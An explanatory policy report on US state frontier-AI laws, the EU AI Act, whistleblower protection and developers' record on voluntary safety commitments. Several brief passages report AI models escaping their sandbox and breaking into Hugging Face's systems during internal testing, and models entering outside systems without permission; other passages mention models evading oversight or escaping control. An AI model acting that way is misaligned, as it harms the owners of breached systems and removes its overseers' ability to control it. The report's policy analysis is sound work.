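# Minimum standards for AI transparency, accountability and whistleblower protection: what they need to contain and where they already exist

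## What minimum standards for AI are and where they exist

A minimum standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal duty that every covered AI company, or organisation that uses AI, must meet whatever it has promised voluntarily. It remains free to do more. As of December 2026, the main examples are three US state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, and the European Union's AI Act. The state laws apply only to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They mostly require these developers to provide information: a published account of how they handle severe risks, a report on each new model, and prompt notice to the state after a serious incident. The AI Act covers the same developers and many other makers and users of AI.

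Voluntary commitments can contain the same promises. Several large developers were publishing safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and manage severe risks from their models, before any law required it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, notes this practice in its findings and justifies a binding rule on the grounds that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Companies can decline to make voluntary commitments, and they can usually change or drop the ones they have made.

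SB 53 combines self-regulation with legal enforcement. A large developer writes its own framework and chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, but it must publish the framework, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not follow it. The statute lists ten topics the framework must cover but largely leaves its quality to the developer, and it sets no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model.

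A minimum standard also differs from a limit on what other lawmakers may require, though one statute can contain both. SB 53 sets minimum requirements for companies, but it also preempts, or overrides, any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois likewise reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Congress could preempt state laws in the same way. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one attempt, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. A federal law that preempted only weaker state rules would still set a national minimum, but one that preempted all of them would also set the maximum that a state could require.

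### Transparency, accountability and whistleblower protection

Transparency means that outsiders, whether the public or only a regulator, can learn what a company does. SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks and reports on new models on their websites. They must also send confidential summaries of the risks from models they run in-house to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

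Accountability means that someone can check a company's statements and impose consequences if they are false or the company has broken a rule. Whistleblower protection means that a worker can report a danger or a violation and the employer may not punish them for it.

Transparency, accountability and whistleblower protection are each weak alone. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer skips the test before a release and reports that it went well. Readers of the report have only the company's word. The attorney general could sue over the false statement, but first has to find out that it is false, and the people who know are the employees who would have run the test. They have good reason to keep quiet if the law does not protect them, and speaking up will have no effect if no official can act on what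 they say.

Whistleblower protection also depends on transparency and accountability rules, because without a published framework or a legal duty there may be no violation to report. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained of this in an open letter in June 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. A legislature can close that gap by creating duties whose breach an employee can report, or by protecting reports of serious danger whether or not anyone has broken a rule, and California has done both within limits.

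### Frontier models and the two tiers of developer

Whether the state laws cover a developer depends mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure and can't be known for certain before the model exists. All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations, though the European AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or add one below it.

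Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Developers below that threshold have fairly light duties. When they release a frontier model, they must publish a transparency report, which need only give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company. They must also tell the state about four kinds of critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death.

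Large developers must do all this and publish a safety framework. Their transparency reports must also summarise the results of assessing the model for catastrophic risk. The state laws define this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

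The main penalty clause in each of the three laws covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and publishes nothing about it breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot fine it under that clause. For smaller developers, the publication duty is therefore closer to a strong instruction than a full minimum standard.

### How the laws arose

The state laws grew out of SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill tried to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models by regulating their developers directly. After the veto, Newsom asked academic and policy leaders Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a working group on what California should do instead.

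*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill. It recommended that industry publish information about its systems, to standards set by policymakers, and that independent parties be able to check safety claims. The working group drew on the history of consumer products and energy policy, and found that AI developers had no settled norms for openness and disclosed little in key areas. It named three main ways to increase transparency: whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and public disclosure. It also recommended a system for reporting harmful events after release, and thresholds that lawmakers can revise as the technology changes.

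Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed this plan. A California Assembly committee analysis called it much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, and reports that Newsom offered it as a blueprint for other states.

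Several of the bill's findings repeat the working group's principles almost word for word. However, the working group listed three instruments of transparency, and the California Legislature kept whistleblower protection and public disclosure but dropped third-party evaluation. Consistent with this omission, the body of the law requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators and the extent of their involvement with each model, but does not require it to hire any.

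So SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, views the law more favorably. It says SB 53 leaves risk management to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. That is a generous reading, because the law contains no audit duty and no specific power of inspection. The state's tools are its review of incident reports, the confidential risk summaries, the ban on misleading statements and the attorney general's power to sue. The report concedes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation and better information on serious incidents. It is also not fully independent, since Singer and Cuéllar worked on the original California Report too. The first annual summaries of incident reports and employee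 reports under SB 53, due from January 2027, will help by providing official figures.

New York first passed a stricter bill than California's, then amended it to be more like California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the amendments removed a yearly independent audit requirement, a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and protections for employees and contractors who raised safety concerns. They also adopted California's definitions and lowered the maximum penalties. New York went further than California in one respect, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services may write rules and can consider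 additional reporting duties, so the minimum there can rise without a new statute. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois restored much of what New York had taken out when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), Illinois legislators generally chose the stronger version where the California and New York laws differed, and they added the first state requirement for outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* generally applies from January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to commission an audit start on January 1, 2028. During 2027, a large developer's transparency report in Illinois must therefore summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though in practice the developer will already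 have one because California requires it.

DLA Piper sees the three laws as an emerging de facto national standard. That seems right for publication, since people in any state can read a framework that a company posts to satisfy California. The description fits whistleblower protection less well. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, notes that SB 53's special protections cover employees based in California, so a colleague doing the same job in another state may have none of them.

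In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. A Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Signing is optional, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must still show the regulator that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

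### What each regime covers

The table marks which kinds of duty each regime contains. It includes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a pending federal bill.

| Regime | Publication | Incident reports | Audits | Whistleblowers | Vulnerable people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | Yes | No |
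| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | In part | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Under the EU's Code, developers send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They should normally bring in independent evaluators for new frontier models. These evaluators study the model itself, whereas the Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed the required procedures. Whistleblower protection comes mostly from a separate EU directive, which covers employees whose contracts fall under EU law.

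New York is marked "No" under whistleblowers because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Workers there are still covered by the state's general whistleblower law, which Sayidali and colleagues single out as an exception because most states protect only reports of legal violations.

The last column covers people whom AI can harm more easily or who have little say in its use, such as children or job applicants whom an automated system screens. The AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in harmful ways. The three state frontier laws have no comparable rule because they deal with catastrophes. American states regulate these everyday harms in other provisions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, Connecticut's SB 5 of 2026 combines rules on companion chatbots and automated hiring tools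 with protections for frontier whistleblowers. Those protections took effect on October 1, 2026. Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* notes that the frontier provisions require no public disclosure.

The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is just as narrow in subject but would apply much more widely. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025, with five co-sponsors from both parties, and it went to committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The bill has no compute threshold and would cover employees and contractors of practically any business. It would protect reports of lawbreaking and of a substantial and specific danger from AI. It would not require any company to publish or report anything, so disclosure would still depend on state laws.

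Elsewhere, the nearest counterpart is South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. It requires operators of AI systems above a compute threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout the systems' lives and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services that are open to the public and can sway opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. At the end of 2025, the United Kingdom had no statute aimed at frontier developers, and its AI Security Institute tested models by agreement with the companies. The UK's general whistleblowing law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, protects workers who report a danger to health or safety, even when nobody has broken a law.

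## Judging whether a binding rule is needed: the record of voluntary commitments

The United Kingdom and the US federal government still rely mainly on voluntary commitments from AI developers. A legislature considering binding rules needs to know how well developers have kept their commitments and why they failed where they did, because a law can address only some causes of failure.

Three kinds of evidence would count against the voluntary approach: companies breaking promises they still claim to uphold, withdrawing promises because competitors will not match them, and publishing less once publishing starts to help rivals or people who want to sue. A broken promise suggests that nobody was checking, which a regulator could do. If a company withdraws a promise under competition, that suggests it was unwilling to accept the disadvantage of keeping the promise alone, and a rule that binds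 every competitor could reduce that disadvantage.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House on developing powerful models. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its dangers), protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which would let a thief run it) and reporting publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations.

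*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. At least ten companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

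Most of those zeros do not prove that a company broke a promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and a company might protect its model weights well without describing how. The method can also overstate a company's performance. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they make no models that generate either.

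Public reporting is the better test, because a company that publishes nothing has failed to do what it promised. The average score on that commitment was 64%. Every company had reported what its models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five of the 16 had reported safety evaluations. However, the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the leading ones of 2023, or than the company's own best at the time, so some of the other 11 may have had nothing they had committed to report.

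Much of this uncertainty exists because the White House did not define what would count as keeping the commitments or set up any monitoring. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it, fit each company's role in the industry, and require companies to report publicly on what they did. The advice also applies to statutes, since a law that told companies to "advance privacy" would be about as hard to enforce as the voluntary promise was to score.

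The commitments that 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are a clearer case of failure. The companies promised to develop safety frameworks for severe risks and to be open with outsiders. France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, both signed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that neither had published a framework two years later.

### Disclosure that rose and then fell

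*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures transparency more broadly, covering how much developers disclose about how they build, test and release their main model and how people use it. A company earns one point for each item it discloses adequately, up to 100. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to just under 41 in the 2025 edition.

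The size of that drop is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and scored a different set of companies, including xAI and Alibaba for the first time. xAI got only 14 points. Comparing each company's 2025 score with its own 2024 score removes the effect of the changed set of companies. On that comparison, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new indicators may still account for part of those losses, and the small ones could easily be noise. A few disclosures can be compared directly because the item stayed the same. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

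Some of the earlier rise came from companies' willingness to answer an outsider's questions, which they could withdraw at any time. For the 2024 edition, the researchers stopped relying on what companies had already made public and asked each one to submit a report. Companies responded with new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The next year, Anthropic and Mistral were among the companies that did not submit a report, so the researchers had to gather the information themselves.

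Disclosure may have fallen because it had become a greater commercial and legal risk. The pattern of what companies withheld fits this explanation but does not prove it. They were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and with what effects. Compute and usage figures are useful to competitors, and training data is the subject of copyright suits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these topics. They also found that five of the largest developers ranked in the middle, and suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one.

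The index is only indirect evidence for someone drafting a frontier safety law, because much of it concerns matters such as data sources and labour that SB 53 and its counterparts do not cover. A fall in the total score is therefore weak evidence that companies disclosed less about catastrophic risk.

### Pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, addresses catastrophic risk more directly. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies on the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies that had also been graded the previous December, four did worse and only Meta did better.

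The index's grades deserve limited weight. Reviewers chose their own weightings, and a company gains credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is a policy position rather than a safety practice. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold, and that some had made stopping depend on what competitors do. This finding depends less on the reviewers' judgment, because anyone can compare successive versions of a company's framework.

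Anthropic's change is the best documented because the company explained it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out capability levels that would require stronger safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds risk reports every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which the company calls nonbinding and will grade itself on.

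When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it partly blamed the science of evaluation. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the slower studies had not shown that the risk was high, and by the time one finished, a more powerful model was available. A company that can't tell whether it has crossed its own threshold has a weak case for asking others to stop. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

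Although the company had an obvious interest in presenting the change this way, its reasons are useful for judging what a law could do. A law that bound every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage of stopping, and government agencies could help with security against foreign states. But a threshold in a statute would be as hard to apply as a voluntary one until the tests improve.

The change was not a breach either, because Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Anthropic could therefore rewrite the pledge to pause even if others were relying on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in its changelog between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026.

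Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) argues from the index that the voluntary system started to erode before governments had a durable replacement. That is only partly right, since SB 53 had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its pledge. The law did not prevent this because it lets each developer choose its own thresholds and responses. Anthropic also meets its legal duties partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the attorney general may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. To prevent such a retreat, a legislature would have to write the condition for pausing into the statute or limit how far a company may weaken a published framework.

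### What companies did without being told to

Developers also did a good deal before any law required it. Anthropic published its first policy two years before Newsom signed SB 53, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better classifiers, which are filters that block material useful for making chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, it activated the stricter set of safeguards that includes these classifiers. The company's account of its own motives is hard to check, but lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels used the developers' frameworks, which had already been tested, as a model.

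Some companies have also disclosed embarrassing incidents. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, although SB 53 did not require it to report the incident (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach but had not said who was behind it. Anthropic has since reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident of its own, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

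Disclosures like these count in favour of the companies that made them. They do not show how common such incidents are, because a developer that reports no incidents may have had none or may have kept them quiet. Voluntary reporting also puts the more candid company at a disadvantage, because only that company gets the bad publicity.

OpenAI now argues that voluntary measures are not enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the United States needs mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. He said OpenAI supported the California, New York and Illinois laws and endorsed four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. OpenAI had not backed some of these bills before, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

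There are reasons to be somewhat skeptical of this. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI's position on legislation did not match its leaders' reassuring public statements. A large developer can also absorb compliance costs more easily than a small one, though Lehane wants the rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Still, a company that asks for a rule presumably thinks it can operate under it, which weakens the objection that binding minimums are unworkable.

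### The White House Accord of September 2026

Meanwhile, the federal government has chosen another voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord.

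Under the two-page accord, as Mascellino describes it, a company should have four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team tests whether this monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though according to the text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

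The accord originally had no timetable. On December 3, 2026, after meeting with the companies, the White House published five deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them as follows.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
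| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some respects. A commitment to hire an auditor by a given day is clearly either met or missed, unlike a commitment to advance privacy. If the companies keep to the timetable, they will also have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires its first audits.

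Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five deadlines requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. No one can penalise a company that sets its "minimum internal standards" too low or ignores them. A drafter could keep the four layers and add a date for the audit report, a recipient outside the company, and a penalty.

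The administration's other voluntary arrangement is even harder to assess, because outsiders cannot tell whether companies are following terms that the administration has kept confidential. The arrangement is a framework for government review of frontier models, and it supports an executive order of June 2, 2026. In a letter of September 9, ARI (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, and its allies asked the president to release the framework.

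### How much the record proves

All these studies rest largely on what companies choose to publish, so they can miss good practice that a company keeps private, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Bad practice can also go unseen, since the Future of Life Institute, for example, has to assume that official reports are true. Insiders could correct the record, but some have had reason to keep quiet, including former OpenAI staff whose exit agreements restricted criticism of the company. The safest reading is that nobody outside the companies knows how well they have kept most of their promises. That is enough to justify a duty to disclose, without any need to show bad faith.

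The record also has no control group, because every leading developer faced voluntary commitments, commercial pressure and the prospect of regulation at the same time. No one can say what any of them would have done without making commitments. The first companies to sign the White House commitments scored 69% on average, against 45% for those that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better even before they signed. They also noted in 2025 that there was still little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory AI rules work better.

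A company that breaks a voluntary commitment might also break a law. Few employers, for example, posted the audits that New York City's law on automated hiring tools calls for. A statute can be as vague and as poorly monitored as a pledge, but it adds a penalty and treats competitors equally.

There is some evidence that the frontier laws affect behaviour. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, though more capable models might have led them to do this anyway. Four of the five also weakened their pledges to pause while their frameworks were getting longer. The laws may well have improved the documents they required, but they did not require firmer commitments and did not produce them.

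Comparing disclosure before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would be a better test. The 2025 transparency index is a partial baseline because researchers scored companies before then. Researchers could score the same companies again on the same indicators, separating items the law requires, such as assessments of severe risks, from those it doesn't cover, such as training data. The law would be the most likely cause if only the required items improved, but if both groups improved, there was probably another cause.

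How much proof a legislature should demand depends on the rule it is considering. A duty to publish a framework and risk assessments would be a small burden on developers that already do so, and it would supply information that is now missing. The existing record is enough to justify it. A duty to stop at a fixed threshold could make a company lose its market position. The evidence that companies will not keep such a pledge alone is fairly strong, but so is Anthropic's evidence that nobody can yet measure the threshold reliably. A legislature would need an answer to that measurement problem before imposing the duty.

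The low scores matter more here than the averages, because a minimum standard is meant to change the behaviour of the companies that do least. Scores on the White House commitments ran from 13% to 83%, and on the transparency index from 14 to 95. But several of the companies near the bottom, such as Apple and the image generator Midjourney, probably do not train models large enough to fall under the state frontier laws.

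## Deciding which companies are covered and what they must publish

To cover the companies that disclose least, a legislature has to define them in terms a court can apply. California, New York and Illinois use two thresholds. Their laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and those that also have revenue above $500 million must meet the full set of duties. The EU uses a single threshold of 10^25 operations, but the AI Office can cover models below it or exempt models above it.

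### Estimating a model's training compute

A developer can estimate compute before training starts with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Processing each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes about four more operations per parameter for each token to work out how to adjust the parameters. Three hypothetical models illustrate the thresholds.

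| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Over the states' 10^26? | Over the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^11 (500 billion) | 4 × 10^13 (40 trillion) | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 10^11 (100 billion) | 2 × 10^13 (20 trillion) | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 3.7 × 10^10 (37 billion) | 1.5 × 10^13 (15 trillion) | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

The developer of the 500-billion-parameter model has to meet all the state requirements only if its revenue is also high enough. If it were a start-up with $50 million in revenue, it would have to report incidents but would only need to publish the short transparency report. The developer of the 100-billion-parameter model has no state duties for that model, however rich the company is.

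The formula covers only the initial training run. The state laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold. SB 53 does not mention compute spent on abandoned trial runs or on generating training data, so a developer close to the threshold has some room to decide whether to count it. A business that lightly adapts another company's frontier model seems to fall outside the law, which defines a frontier developer by how much compute the business itself has used.

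The revenue test counts affiliates, so a company can't avoid the rules by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. For example, SpaceX's revenue counts towards xAI's total. The law firm Steptoe, in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, suggests that affiliates could include major investors. But SB 53 defines an affiliate by control, so a large minority stake may not make an investor an affiliate.

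### What the thresholds miss

The relation between a model's training compute and its capabilities changes over time. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), attributes the company's faster releases partly to advances in reasoning that produce new capabilities "without as much training". A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss some models that are as capable as those it once covered. The California Legislature anticipated this and found that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

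Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but a laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell could train one of the world's most capable models and have to publish only the short report. California's original threshold of $100 million would have covered more such companies. Lawmakers raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

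Outsiders also have trouble checking which developers are over the threshold. Wan and colleagues found that training compute is among the things developers are most secretive about, and SB 53 does not require them to publish it. New York and Illinois partly solve this by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state. New York's statement must give the company's business names and addresses and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The regulator can see from these filings which companies accept that the law applies to them, but not which companies wrongly believe they are exempt.

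California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It has to favour tests that a developer can apply before training and that other people can verify. Any change still needs a new statute, because the department can only make recommendations and lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The EU's AI Office can act on a single model without waiting for legislation, though this makes it harder for developers near the threshold to predict their duties. A drafter could combine the two approaches by presuming that models above the compute threshold are covered and letting a regulator add or exempt models on published criteria.

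Even a clearly covered company may do dangerous work outside the law's scope, because it must publish the main report only when it releases a model. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

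### Whether the rules favour large companies

OpenAI's request revived an old criticism of AI regulation, that it protects the companies already in the lead. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the extra staff, technology and internal reviews could form a regulatory "moat" around established developers. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Governor Newsom that early-stage companies often could not absorb compliance costs that large ones could.

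The charge is weak against the current publication duties. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs around $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that can spend that much can afford to publish a release date, a list of languages and a contact address, and it has to publish little else until its revenue passes $500 million. The politics of SB 53 do not fit the charge well either. Anthropic supported the bill, but OpenAI did not until Newsom had signed it, and several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded amendments.

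This objection is stronger against what OpenAI now proposes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. If a law required such monitoring of every frontier developer, the added cost would be a noticeable burden for a small one. Kimura himself thinks that OpenAI may gain an advantage and that the protections may still be necessary. A legislature could limit the advantage by applying expensive duties only above the revenue threshold, but this would leave some capable models unmonitored.

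### What a developer must publish or send to the state

The safety framework comes first, since most of the other duties refer back to it. In California, a large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

1. using national, international and industry standards
2. setting and testing the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards based on the results
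4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
5. using outside evaluators
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow the framework
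10. managing catastrophic risk from in-house use, including models that evade oversight

A duty to describe an approach is much weaker than a duty to adopt one. The Assembly committee said developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. New York's list is nearly the same. METR reads the New York law as demanding more detail, but Wiley describes its language as the same as California's.

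The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time, even to weaken it, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A weaker rule can therefore take effect up to 30 days before the public learns of it.

Developers must publish the transparency report by the day they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must summarise in it their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and anything else they did to follow the framework. They can put this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. They do not have to publish the report early enough for anyone to object before release.

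The developer also has a large say in when a modified model needs a new report, because the framework sets out how the developer decides. In February 2026, for example, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, as Gallagher writes on the group's behalf in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Google replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that the mode had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven.

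Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, though a developer may set another reasonable schedule. New York has a similar requirement. These summaries cover a period that the public reports miss, when a company's staff are using a model that nobody outside has seen. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments public. The final law does not define internal use, so it is unclear whether the term includes testing an unfinished model. It also requires a summary of "any" assessment, so how much the state learns depends on how often the company's framework requires one.

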